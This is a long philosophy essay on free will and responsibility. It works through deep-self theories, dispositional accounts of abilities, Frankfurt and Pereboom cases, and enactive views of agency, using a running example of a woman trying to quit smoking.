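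Sripada instead argues that a weak-willed action can express something the agent cares about. He thinks a person's cares can conflict and some can be bad, and that an action expresses her self if it expresses any one of them. For example, if a woman devoted to her husband flirts with a colleague out of vanity, her flirting expresses a small part of her, and she is responsible for it. Likewise, a dieter who gives in to temptation may be expressing self-indulgence or a lack of concern for her future.

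But the unwilling addict presumably cares about pleasure too, and the drug gives him pleasure. Sripada replies that the addict ranks his health and relationships far above pleasure, so taking the drug does not express his self. This reply is hard to reconcile with Sripada's account of weakness, because the dieter may rank her health above eating just as firmly. His account should therefore either excuse both because of their rankings or hold both responsible because of one small supporting care. Sripada might do better to say that the addict's interest in pleasure adds too little to a craving that would have moved him anyway, though he would then have to say how much influence is enough.

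The problem matters outside philosophers' examples. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that Sripada's account holds people struggling to recover from addiction responsible for their relapses. The objection seems fair, because real addicts often do care about something the drug gives them, such as relief or company. It is less damaging to the account if responsibility comes in degrees, as Sripada sometimes allows when he speaks of mitigating it.

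Someone could also deny that blame requires an action to express anything deep. Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that resentment can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the agent's cares or judgements. On this view, Ana's sister can be justifiably angry about Thursday without first establishing that smoking expresses who Ana is. That may be right about anger, but it leaves open whether Ana acted freely.

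### JoJo's upbringing

Susan Wolf thinks that acting from one's deepest values is not enough for responsibility. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), she describes JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side, models himself on him, and grows up to imprison, torture and kill people on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding yes. He seems to meet both Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions, yet Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

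Nobody could choose their own deepest values, since a person would already need values in order to choose. Wolf requires only that the agent be sane, meaning able to know right from wrong and to see the world for what it is. JoJo lacks this ability. Someone with a kind upbringing did not choose her values either, but she can recognise what is worth valuing.

Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested whether other people share Wolf's reaction. They gave students at Bowling Green State University different versions of the story and asked how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with 4 meaning "somewhat". When the story did not mention his childhood, the average answer was 5.8, and half the students chose 7. When it described his upbringing in a country cut off from the outside world, the average was 4.77. The upbringing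 evidently reduced the blame but did not remove it, as Wolf had expected it would.

This is weak evidence against her theory, however. Faraci and Shoemaker report that their own students found it hard to believe that JoJo could fail to see that torture is wrong. Any survey respondent who shared their doubt was judging JoJo as someone who had the ability that Wolf says he lacks.

A follower of Frankfurt can accept that JoJo is responsible. Frankfurt allowed that two people can each be fully responsible for the same thing, as when they flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. So JoJo's father may deserve blame without JoJo deserving any less. Full responsibility seems easier to accept in JoJo's case than in the case of someone brainwashed overnight. In his introduction to the anthology *Free Will* (1982), Watson conceded that brainwashing is a problem for his own account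 as well as Frankfurt's, and Derk Pereboom's manipulation cases raise the same problem for compatibilists generally.

Sripada has an answer for some of these cases. Patty Hearst robbed a bank with the radical group that had kidnapped her. He suggests that the robbery came from attitudes her captors had drilled into her, not from her deep self. This answer depends on her having had her own cares before the kidnapping. JoJo had no earlier self for his father to override, so on Sripada's account his cruelty seems to be fully his own.

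### What makes a value one's own

Suppose Ben, a smoker, says calmly and sincerely that his health matters more to him than smoking. Yet he has never tried to stop, ignores his doctor's warnings and feels nothing when his cough gets worse. If endorsing something is enough to value it, Ben values his health but fails to act on that value. He is mistaken about what he values if values instead consist in a pattern of feeling, attention and choice.

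Frankfurt's account is closer to the first answer, because it bases free will on the desire that a person identifies with. Watson's is mixed. He said that our values are the principles and ends that we would put forward in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good life. But he added that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act in suitable circumstances, this would count against that person's having it, so Ben's sincerity is not enough even for Watson.

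Sripada firmly takes the opposite view. He imagines a man with a puritanical upbringing who believes that he cares about sexual propriety. The man keeps reaching the same judgement however calmly he reflects, but he may really care about pleasing his family and church instead. We could look for signs of this in what he does far from home, or in whether he is ashamed or only afraid of being found out.

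Accounts based on endorsement do better when people change. If Ben decides tonight that he must look after himself, he has no pattern of healthy living yet, but it would be harsh to say that he doesn't value his health until he has one. Sripada can say that Ben has already acquired the relevant dispositions, which need not show yet, just as a poison is still a poison if the person who swallows it takes an antidote. Conduct is then evidence that Ben cares about his health, but no particular act is part of the caring. A stricter view would hold that the actual pattern of conduct over time makes the value what it is, so Ben doesn't value his health yet.

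Neither endorsement nor a pattern of caring requires a faculty of will, unless endorsing is itself an irreducible act of choice. But the environment plays a different role in each. If values depend on inner endorsement, Ben's surroundings can cause him to endorse something or prevent him from acting on it, but they are not part of his valuing it. If values are dispositions, describing them means mentioning his surroundings, but an exact duplicate of Ben on another street would still have the same values. His surroundings would be part of his valuing only on the stricter view that the pattern consists of his actual dealings with them over the years.

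The environment plays a different role in Wolf's condition. She asks whether JoJo can correct his values in light of what is really worth valuing, regardless of whether they come from endorsement or a lifelong pattern. The answer depends on what he can learn from the people and events around him, as well as on what he already cares about.

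## Free will as a set of dispositions

On Watson's account, Ana is responsible for buying cigarettes on Thursday only if she was able to act on her values and did not. We therefore need an account of what it means to be able to do something one does not do. In 1912, G. E. Moore suggested a conditional analysis, on which a person could have done otherwise if and only if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. Later compatibilists such as A. J. Ayer defended similar views. Nothing on the pavement would have stopped Ana if she had chosen to walk on, so on the conditional analysis she could have walked on.

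If the analysis is right, people can have the ability to do otherwise even in a deterministic world. Determinism fixes what Ana actually chooses, but under the analysis, her ability to do otherwise depends on what she would have done if she had chosen differently. That different choice would have required a slightly different past or slightly different laws.

The standard objection, as presented by Vetter and Jaster (2017) in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, concerns Betty, who is in a coma and cannot raise her arm. She could try to raise it only if she were out of the coma, and then she would succeed. Because she would raise her arm if she tried, the analysis wrongly implies that she is able to. Keith Lehrer gave a similar example of a man who cannot bring himself to touch red sweets because they remind him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to. Likewise,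 if Ana's craving had made her unable to choose to walk on, it would hardly matter that she would have walked on if she had chosen to.

The analysis also implies that people lack abilities they have. Someone who can do a handstand does not lose the ability by stepping onto a rocking boat, though she would fall over if she tried one there. Whittle (2010) writes in *Dispositional Abilities* that the coma objection helped persuade many compatibilists to look for a kind of freedom that does not require the ability to do otherwise.

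### Masks and finks

Dispositions have a similar problem. A fragile vase in thick packing would survive a blow, which counts against the natural definition of a fragile vase as one that would break if someone struck it. Dry wood is disposed to burn when heated, yet it does not burn in a vacuum chamber. Philosophers say that the packing and the vacuum *mask* these dispositions, which means preventing them from showing without removing them.

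A *fink* removes a disposition at the moment it is tested. C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a device that cuts the current as soon as anything touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it would lose that disposition if anyone touched it. David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who would harden a fragile glass the instant it was struck. A concrete block wired to a bomb *mimics* fragility, since it would break if struck but is not fragile.

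A vase's fragility depends mainly on what it is made of, while what would happen if someone struck it also depends on its surroundings. Michael Smith, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin think the old compatibilists overlooked the same kind of difference in their account of abilities. In their view, Moore was right to treat abilities as something like dispositions, but he used too simple an account of dispositions. Critics call the three the new dispositionalists.

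Fara holds that a person is able to do something in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries to in those circumstances. Smith is more concerned with thought. In one of his examples, John goes blank when someone asks him a hard question after his talk, and he thinks of the answer a little later without having learned anything. Smith concludes that John could have thought of it when he was asked, because he would have done so in many slightly different situations, and the same structure in his mind explains his success in all of them.

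The new dispositionalists say that Ana was able to walk past the shop even if the past and the laws guaranteed that she would go in, just as a glass that nobody strikes can be fragile in a deterministic world. This also gives them an answer to the Consequence Argument. Ana cannot change the past or the laws because she has no disposition to change them when she tries, but it doesn't follow that she cannot walk past a shop, since she is disposed to do that when she tries.

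### Vihvelin's definition

Vihvelin's account is the most detailed. Put simply, a thing has a disposition if something about its own make-up would produce the response in enough fair trials, provided that it kept that make-up long enough. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, gives the exact definition from her 2013 book, which amounts to this:

*An object x is disposed at time t to give response R to stimulus S if and only if x has, at t, some intrinsic property B such that, for some later time t′, in a suitable proportion of the test cases in which S occurs and x keeps B until t′, S and x's having B are together an x-complete cause of R.*

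An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of what is around it. For the wood, B is its chemical composition. A test case is a fair trial, with no masks or mimics, so heating the wood in a vacuum doesn't count. Requiring x to keep B deals with finks, because we then consider what the wire would do if it stayed live. An x-complete cause includes every intrinsic property of x needed for the effect, though it may leave out things outside x, such as oxygen. Vihvelin requires only a suitable proportion of cases because even a fragile vase may survive a blow to a strong spot.

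For many abilities to act, x is a person, S is her trying to do something, and R is her doing it. Vihvelin says that a person tries to do something when her intention or desire to do it now leads her to start doing what she believes will help. To test whether Ana can ride a bicycle, we would give her a bicycle and a road, and make sure that nobody would knock her off.

Vihvelin calls these abilities narrow. A narrow ability consists of a skill together with the mental and physical capacity to use it. A wide ability is a narrow ability in surroundings that allow its use. Kittle, in *Abilities to do otherwise*, illustrates the difference with two equally good cyclists:

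| | Skill | Narrow ability | Wide ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, sober, with her bicycle and an open road | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selene, sober, locked in her house without a key | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tom, after drinking a bottle of vodka | Yes | No | No |

When the tobacconist locks up early, Ana keeps her narrow ability to buy cigarettes and loses the wide ability to buy them there.

### The intervener who never acts

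In 1969 Harry Frankfurt tried to show that moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. In a standard version of his example, Jones intends to murder the mayor. Unknown to Jones, a scientist called Black has put a device in his brain that will force him to commit the murder if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so the device does nothing. He seems fully responsible for the murder, although he could not have avoided it.

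The new dispositionalists reply that Jones could have avoided it. Fara compares the device to the vacuum chamber, because it would stop Jones from exercising his ability but does not remove it. Vihvelin calls it a fink. All three think we should ignore Black when we ask what Jones is able to do, just as we ignore the packing when we ask whether the vase is fragile.

Whittle objects that there are two kinds of ability here. Sally can sing, but she freezes whenever her aunt is in the room. She has the *global* ability to sing, since she succeeds in a wide range of circumstances, but she lacks the *local* ability to sing in front of her aunt. Similarly, Jones has the global ability to spare the mayor but lacks the local ability to do so with the device in his head. To show that the local ability usually matters more for responsibility, Whittle describes Ben, an excellent swimmer who can't save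 a drowning child because someone has tied him to a chair. Ben is not to blame, even though he can swim in most circumstances.

Smith replies that the ropes actually hold Ben back, while Black's device has no effect on Jones. Whittle answers that something can limit what is possible without doing anything. If an oven would blow itself up as soon as anyone switched it on, it cannot cook dinner, even if nobody touches the switch. The oven is a good analogy for what Jones can do. Smith is still right that we blame Jones and excuse Ben because only Ben met with actual interference. But that explanation depends on how each man's conduct came about and doesn't require that Jones could have done otherwise, so it supports Frankfurt's view at least as much as Smith's.

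Whittle also doubts that responsibility requires the global ability. In one example, captors in a concentration camp have conditioned Olive to obey every order except the rare ones from Derek, which she can refuse. Derek tells her to smash some windows, and she does. She would fail to disobey in most circumstances, but she seems responsible for smashing the windows because she could have refused this order.

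Two other characters raise a harder problem for the compatibilist. Alice has a phobia that makes her unable to decide to hold a spider. Stella steals after careful thought. She has often decided against stealing before, but a deterministic law ensures that anyone with her exact brain state in her circumstances will steal. Dispositionalists want to say that Alice cannot hold the spider and that Stella could have refrained. Whittle asks why the phobia removes an ability when Stella's brain state only masks one. The reason cannot be that phobias last longer, since we can suppose that Alice's lasts only a week.

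One natural answer is that Alice would refuse the spider whatever anyone offered her, while a policeman in the doorway would have put Stella into a different brain state. This seems the right kind of difference, but it lies in how the two women respond to reasons, and analysing what they would do if they tried does not capture that. Smith's account comes closer because it focuses on people's capacity to form the beliefs and desires they ought to have.

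### A bouncing egg

Clarke argues that Vihvelin's definition gives things dispositions they don't have. A soft-boiled egg dropped on the floor splatters, but if it kept its mass and shape when it landed, it would bounce. Its mass and shape can therefore serve as property B, so the definition implies that the egg is disposed to bounce.

The same problem arises for people. The nerves from Sam's brain to his right shoulder are connected, but so loosely that they would disconnect if he tried to raise his arm. If he tried and they stayed connected, the arm would go up. By Vihvelin's definition, he is able to raise it, which seems wrong. She could perhaps rule out properties that a thing would lose through its own inner workings, while still allowing for outside devices such as the one on the live wire. She would then have to deny that a fink can ever be internal, but Lewis, whose theory she builds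 on, accepted that it can.

The coma objection also applies in a new form. A medieval knight cannot look for an iPhone, because he does not know what one is and so cannot try to find one. He might still satisfy the definition, since he might well look for one if he tried. The definition also leaves out the ability to decide, which many people consider central to free will. Ana decided to stop smoking without first trying to decide to stop. She may have tried to make up her mind, as Mele suggested, but Clarke points out that people can decide something without first intending to settle it there and then.

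Clarke's most important objection would remain even if Vihvelin repaired the definition. Whether a vase breaks depends on how hard someone strikes it, how fragile it is, and perhaps chance; it is not up to the vase. If Ana's abilities have the same structure as fragility, whether she exercises one depends on whether the right stimulus occurs, and Clarke asks how exercising it could ever be up to her. He notes that determinism is not the source of this problem, so a reply to the Consequence Argument does not solve it.

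Vihvelin answers that people have control because of their particular dispositions, including those to imagine alternatives, weigh them, and criticise their own motives. A vase has no dispositions like these. Control could plausibly come from how such dispositions work together, even though no single one provides it. But Clarke can reasonably ask how this happens, and Vihvelin's definition does not explain this. Helen Steward avoids the question by treating an ability to act as a power to do something or refrain from it, which is how Scotus understood the will. However, her view leaves this two-way power without further explanation.

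### Whether abilities are dispositions at all

Vihvelin answers the coma objection more carefully than Moore did. If the coma has damaged whatever normally moves Betty's arm, she has lost her disposition to raise it. If the coma only prevents her from trying, she can still raise her arm in one sense, but she lacks the further dispositions needed to choose to.

Vetter and Jaster change the example to address this. Suppose the coma stops Betty from having any thoughts or desires, but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one mental state to the next. She keeps all her dispositions, including those for adding 279 and 315 in her head. But in one important sense she cannot add them, because she cannot begin. They conclude that a thing can have a disposition that nothing can ever trigger, whereas an agent with an ability must be able to start using it.

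Fara tries to block this kind of example by denying that things have dispositions for conditions they cannot be in. He says that a rubber ball nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped. As Vetter and Jaster report, Clarke replied in an earlier paper that, on that view, salt would stop being soluble when someone sealed it in an unbreakable jar. That is hard to believe, since the salt would not have changed.

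Vetter and Jaster also argue that people have some abilities without the matching dispositions, because a disposition has to show itself fairly reliably and some abilities do not. Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in record time, but he nearly always fails when he tries. An artist may be able to produce great work but do so only when an idea comes to her in the shower, after months of fruitless trying. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, concludes that neither the new dispositionalism nor a rival view from the theory of knowledge, which treats abilities as dispositions to succeed, works as a general account.

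The new dispositionalists can reply that they meant to explain only the abilities that matter for free will, such as the ability to walk past a shop, and not the ability to set a world record. But resisting a craving may be more like setting a record, because success can be rare. Ana managed it on Monday and failed on Thursday. Suppose that, in the state she was in on Thursday, she would have succeeded in one attempt out of ten. If an ability requires little reliability, she was able to walk past and seems fully to blame, but if it requires as much as fragility does, she was not able to. Vihvelin's "suitable proportion" does not settle how much reliability is required, and the answer may well depend on why we are asking.

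Other compatibilists have stayed closer to the conditional analysis. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), for example, analyze the ability to do otherwise separately for deterministic and indeterministic worlds.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom has an argument that threatens compatibilists whether or not abilities are dispositions. He describes a man called Plum who decides to kill a man called White, and he changes only the reason why Plum thinks as he does:

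1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that he will then decide to kill White, which he would not have done otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons egoistically, and this leads him to kill White.
3. Plum grew up in a community that taught him to reason egoistically.
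4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, with an ordinary upbringing.

In each case Plum weighs his reasons, acts on desires he endorses, and would have acted differently if his reasoning had been different. Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference. It follows that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case, and nobody is responsible in a deterministic world.

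In *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, Turyn (2026) replies that the button masks Plum's ability to choose on the basis of reasons. We often excuse people because of masks. A paramedic who cannot reach a dying man because someone has handcuffed her to a streetlight is not to blame, unless she arranged to be handcuffed. Turyn therefore proposes that a mask excuses someone if it actually interferes with her ability and she is not responsible for the mask.

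Turyn thinks that something masks Plum's ability to choose even though he does choose, which may seem odd. Turyn compares him to a swimmer caught in a current that carries her along the route she would have swum. She still has the ability to swim there, but it is mostly the current that moves her. Turyn thinks Plum's decision likewise depends less on his own ability than it appears to. Determinism does not mask abilities in this way. If it did, it would also mask the fragility of every glass that luckily survived a fall in a deterministic world.

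Pereboom points out that outside influences often affect people's reasoning without destroying their agency. His example is a sports fan whose worst traits come out after his team loses. Turyn says that the fan could have foreseen this and taken precautions, or that he is somewhat less to blame.

Turyn's appeal to degrees creates a difficulty, though. He holds that a partial mask only reduces blame, and he accepts that Plum's own abilities play some part in the decision, so Plum should be partly responsible in the first case. But the argument relies on the thought that he is not responsible at all. The reply also implies that Plum is responsible in the second case, since the programming gave him his abilities and did not interfere with them later. Turyn accepts this, but readers who doubt that Wolf's JoJo is responsible for what his father made of him probably will not.

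### What belongs to Ana and what belongs to the street

Vihvelin holds that two exact duplicates under the same laws must have the same narrow abilities, so these abilities lie wholly within the agent. But she thinks free will also depends on the agent's surroundings. Clarke quotes her as saying that we have "the free will we think we have" through having the right dispositions and being in suitably friendly surroundings. So if a duplicate of Ana wakes up in a locked room, the duplicate lacks some of Ana's free will, though the two are internally identical.

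This makes surroundings part of what free will consists in, but they only have to provide the means and not interfere. Frankfurt would say that the duplicate has lost only freedom of action and that her will is as free as Ana's. The disagreement is partly about words. Ben, tied to his chair, can still decide to save the child and strain at the ropes. The ropes affect what he is to blame for, but whether they also reduce his free will depends on whether the term covers what people do or only what they choose.

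Surroundings can also affect choice and thought, but often only by causing a change in the agent. In Whittle's adaptation of Smith's example of the blank speaker, Johanna cannot think of the answer because a philosopher who terrifies her is in the audience. He takes away her ability by making her nervous, so a duplicate of Johanna as she was before he came in could still answer. Tobacco displays presumably affect Ana in the same way.

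Abilities, like other dispositions, can lie wholly within a person even if we have to mention outside circumstances to describe them. Kittle's example is a frail old man who can walk a short way over flat ground but not down a steep drive, and who has this ability even when he is lying in bed. Similarly, we don't call nail polish soluble in water, although it dissolves if the temperature and pressure are high enough, because we have ordinary conditions in mind.

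Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions depend on surroundings in a stronger sense. She called them extrinsic because a thing can gain or lose them without itself changing. If a locksmith replaces the lock on Ana's front door, her key loses its power to open that door, although the key has not changed. Whittle mentions weight and vulnerability as other examples from McKitrick. A walled town becomes more vulnerable when its allies withdraw, even if nothing inside the walls has changed.

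One possible objection is that the key is still disposed to open locks of the old pattern, wherever they are, and never had any other disposition. Kittle says that a man who can jump 1.2 metres on Earth could jump about 6.8 metres on the Moon. We could say that he gains an ability by going there or, in line with the objection, that he always had the ability to jump 6.8 metres in lunar gravity. But both kinds of disposition can be real, and people care about different ones on different occasions. If Ana is standing on her doorstep, she wants to know whether the key will open that door.

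If McKitrick is right, Ana's surroundings can be part of what gives her an ability, as well as allowing her to use one she already has. Suppose Ana's sister has agreed to answer the phone at any hour, and a call to her would get Ana past the shop. Even before she dials, Ana may be able to resist a craving that she would give in to if she were alone. If her sister's phone then runs out of battery, Ana loses something without knowing it or feeling any different. Vihvelin would say that Ana has kept her narrow ability to resist with help but lost an opportunity to use it. Someone who thinks, as Manuel Vargas does, that the capacities needed for responsibility vary with circumstances could say that Ana is now less able to control herself.

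## Agency as a relation between an agent and its surroundings

If a flat phone battery can leave Ana less able to resist a craving, some of her self-control depends on things outside her. Some philosophers and psychologists go further and think that intention and control belong to the continuing exchange between an agent and its surroundings, much as a conversation belongs to both speakers.

### Dewey's circuit

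At the end of the nineteenth century, many psychologists modelled all behaviour on the reflex. In this model, a sensation causes activity in the brain, which then causes a movement. The American philosopher John Dewey criticised this model in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), using the familiar example of a child who reaches for a candle and burns his fingers.

Dewey described a child reaching for a candle and getting burned as "a circuit, not an arc". In his account, the process begins with the child looking at the candle, which already involves moving his head and eyes. When he reaches, the sight of the candle guides his arm, and the reaching keeps his eyes on the candle. The burn then changes what he sees, which is now a light that hurts to touch. The usual description starts later, with the light as a stimulus and reaching as the response, followed by the burn as a second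 stimulus and pulling back as the second response.

He concluded that "stimulus" and "response" name roles within an activity. A sudden noise is a different experience for someone reading a book than for someone keeping watch alone on a dark night, because what each is already doing affects what she hears. When a child has found that bright lights are sometimes fun, sometimes lead to food and sometimes burn, asking whether to reach for a light is the same as asking what kind of light it is. Ana is in a similar position outside the lit shop, since deciding whether to go in is partly deciding whether to see it as a treat or a trap.

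A critic can accept Dewey's argument and still describe the child's reaching as a chain of causes, with many small steps back and forth between eye, hand and candle. Dewey accepted the usual description in terms of stimulus and response as a rough practical one. His argument shows that we cannot say what the stimulus is without knowing what the agent is doing, but it doesn't show that the candle is part of what the child intends.

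### Habit as will

Dewey gave the surroundings a larger role in *Human Nature and Conduct* (Dewey 1922). He compared habits to breathing, which involves the air as much as the lungs. He wrote that we would laugh at a mason who claimed that his skill was entirely inside him and owed nothing to stone or tools. Dewey thought honesty, courage and spite are also ways in which a person's capacities and the surrounding conditions work together, and that we make the mason's mistake when we treat them as private possessions.

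Dewey also identified habit with the will. A bad habit pushes a person to act and can override her resolutions. Dewey held that all habits are like this, although we tend to think of them as tools that wait until we decide to use them. In his view, habits supply the desires that move people and the skills with which they act, and so "in any intelligible sense of the word will, they are will".

Dewey's main example is a man with bad posture who tells himself to stand up straight. The man braces himself and stands differently for a while, but still badly. Dewey says the order is unnecessary for someone who can stand properly and useless to someone who can't. A heavy drinker who keeps thinking about not drinking is even worse off, because the thought of drink sets off his habit. *Human Nature and Conduct* advises him to find another activity that interests him and concentrate on its first step.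 On this advice, Ana would do better to pack a swimming bag in the morning and go straight from work to the pool than to stand outside the tobacconist's repeating that she won't smoke.

If habits are the will, Dewey has to explain how Ana could resolve to give one up. He says that an aim arises when circumstances get in the way of some habit. Perhaps Ana has always walked up the hill to her sister's house and now has to stop halfway to cough. Her resolution would then come from a conflict between two habits, without a separate power controlling both. Dewey also thought that every habit operates throughout waking life, like a sailor who remains one of the crew when it is not his turn at the wheel. On this view, Ana's habits are all still operating at noon on Tuesday, when she is busy at work.

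The posture example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Dewey drew. He claimed that only a man who can already stand straight can form the right idea of doing so. But people learn to do things they have never done, often by copying others or using a mirror, and they need some idea of the aim to know whether they are getting closer. Dewey was right that ordering oneself to change is often ineffective. That doesn't show that a resolution is only a habit, since Ana made hers in one evening and habits take repetition.

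### Minimal agency

Dewey took it for granted that people are agents. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), tried to say what makes anything an agent, without assuming that it has beliefs, desires or intentions. They gave three conditions:

1. *Individuality.* The system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that the boundary does not depend on an observer.
2. *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is an active source of its exchange with the environment and at least sometimes changes the terms of it.
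3. *Normativity.* It regulates the exchange by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet can't fail to follow its orbit.

The second condition was the hardest to state. It can't require the agent to supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still doing something. Statistical measures of influence also struggle, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues expressed the difference like this:

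*dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)*

*dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)*

*Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q*

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment. The first two lines are symmetrical, with the change in each state depending on both, under a set of conditions *Q*. The third line breaks the symmetry because, over some period *T*, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, *p*. The diver's leg muscles take her from standing on rock to falling freely, and after that gravity mostly determines her motion. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, so the equations illustrate the asymmetry without fully defining it.

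Their full definition replaces the three conditions with a description of how a system could come to meet them. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, helps keep at least one other going, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also needs certain things from its environment, and it adjusts its exchange with that environment in ways that help maintain the network.

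| | Marks itself off | Regulates the exchange | By its own norms | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person shaking from Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Ana crossing the road | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bacterium makes its own membrane, changes how it swims as the concentration of food changes, and dies if it does this badly. The kitten benefits from warmth, but its mother provides it. A tremor comes from the patient's own body, but no norm of her own governs it. The thermostat, which is not one of the paper's examples, clearly fails to qualify as an agent. Its parts don't maintain one another, and they would sit in a drawer for years without decaying. It switches the boiler on, but the owner chose the temperature, and a cold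 house does the thermostat no harm. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside is not a model of agency.

In a note they add that no single part of an agent can be in charge of regulation. A part that followed a fixed rule regardless of the state of the other parts would act on the agent as an outside force does. This resembles Locke's complaint about faculties that give orders. If Ana's will worked this way, she would be subject to it as she is to the weather. Aquinas could reply that the will he described responds to what the intellect presents, so it does not operate regardless of the agent's other parts.

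Ana easily passes the test when she crosses the road to avoid the shop, but she may also pass it when she goes in and buys cigarettes. Smoking harms her body, so buying them seems to fail by the norm of staying alive. But Barandiaran and colleagues also count networks of habits as self-maintaining, with norms of their own, and buying a packet helps maintain Ana's habit of smoking. So on Thursday she succeeded by the norms of one network and failed by those of another. The definition doesn't specify which norms are hers, the question on which Frankfurt, Watson and Sripada disagreed.

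The definition deliberately leaves open whether Ana's intention to stop smoking is a state inside her. Barandiaran and colleagues say that distinctions between goals, desires, intentions and plans belong to more elaborate kinds of agency than the one they describe. Their theory covers bacteria and possibly groups, so it explains something important about agency in general. In *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), Tomczyk compares their approach with the one based on intention, and argues that only theirs can show that groups, or people combined with machines, are autonomous agents.

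### Intentions as constraints

In *Dynamics in Action* (1999), Alicia Juarrero explains intention using the study of complex systems, in which many parts interact and the resulting pattern limits what each part does. She calls such a limit a constraint, and distinguishes two kinds. One kind applies regardless of context, as when E is more common than Z throughout written English. The other makes one thing depend on another, as when U is especially likely after Q, and Juarrero thinks that intentions are of this kind. Before Sunday, Ana's way home had little to do with how she spent her coffee break, but both now depend on her aim of stopping.

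Juarrero uses information theory to describe this narrowing. Suppose that Ana has eight ways of walking home and until Sunday was equally likely to take any of them. An observer who wants to predict her route then faces an uncertainty of

log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Six of the routes pass a tobacconist. If her resolution leaves only the other two, and she is equally likely to take either, the uncertainty falls to

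log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Her intention has removed two bits of uncertainty but left two streets she could take. If one floods, she can take the other and still carry out the same intention. On this account, the intention need not be a separate push that starts her walking, because she was going to walk home anyway.

Guy Van Orden and John Holden gave a similar account in "Intentional Contents and Self-Control" (2002). They wanted to keep the idea of intention in psychology without treating it as a single cause that starts each action from nothing. They argued that an intention emerges from processes in the brain, body and surroundings that affect one another, and then limits what those processes will do. For example, someone who agrees to press a button when a light comes on has narrowed her possible responses before the light appears.

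Van Orden and Holden, with Michael Turvey, later reported that people's response times in simple tasks drift in a pattern of small, quick changes nested in larger, slower ones. They took this as a sign that control is spread through the whole system. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and others replied that a few ordinary processes running at different speeds can together produce much the same pattern. The drift is therefore weak evidence for this view of intention.

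The idea itself also has a problem, because many things besides intentions narrow what a person does. If the police closed the six streets with tobacconists, that would also remove two bits of uncertainty about Ana's route. But if a tobacconist then opened on one of the two remaining streets, Ana's intention would lead her to take the other, while the police cordon would leave her equally likely to take either. So an intention has to be a constraint that adjusts itself to protect an aim. This is very close to Bratman's account of plans, which rule out some options and leave the details for later. Juarrero may have described how a brain and body carry out a plan, in which case she and Bratman need not disagree.

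They would still disagree if some of the narrowing happens outside Ana. She has thrown out her cigarettes, and her sister expects a call at seven. Both make her less likely to smoke on Monday, and Van Orden and Holden have no reason to count only the narrowing in her head.

### Closing the gap between intention and action

James and Froese (2025), in *4E Cognition and the Intention-Action Gap*, apply similar ideas to people who want to change how they live. They report that in studies, people fail to act on their intentions about half the time. James and Froese think the cause is often a mismatch between a person, her habits and the places where she spends her time, rather than the usual diagnosis of a lack of willpower. They mention smoking as a habit that persists despite repeated resolutions to quit.

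James and Froese recommend "intention loading", which means arranging one's surroundings to favour what one wants to do, such as by buying an expensive notebook to get oneself to draw. Such supports can later become unnecessary. A person who learns to meditate with a recording of someone chanting may eventually manage with silent counting. They also describe an "intention-intention gap". For example, someone may resolve to eat healthily while her kitchen is full of junk food, and they describe the kitchen as loaded with a competing intention.

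This last claim is hard to accept literally. Somebody stocked the kitchen intentionally, but a cupboard of crisps does not aim at anything. The other main example, the painter Francis Bacon's studio, is better. Anyone who walked in while he was out could see from the half-finished canvas and the brushes that he meant to produce a picture. When he came back, the canvas would remind him exactly where he had got to. The studio therefore does part of what Bratman says plans do, because it preserves an aim across an interruption.

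James and Froese describe such surroundings as components of our intentions, although they also say they are not concerned with what intentions ultimately are. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the answer, because a notebook that causes someone to draw more often is equally worth buying whether or not it is part of the intention. Their statistic about failure fits Bratman's view equally well, since a habit can also override a plan in the head.

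### Free action over time and across circumstances

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher thinks that people have looked for free will on the wrong timescale. In "Where's the Action?" (2006), he describes a man who jumps when something moves in the grass at his feet, before he is aware of what he has seen. The man then notices that it is a lizard, remembers that he collects lizards, and decides to catch it. He is unaware of much of what the muscles in his hand do, but he chooses to catch the lizard. Gallagher concludes that freedom belongs to actions like this, which take seconds or longer and make sense only in a situation, rather than to the fraction of a second before a muscle moves.

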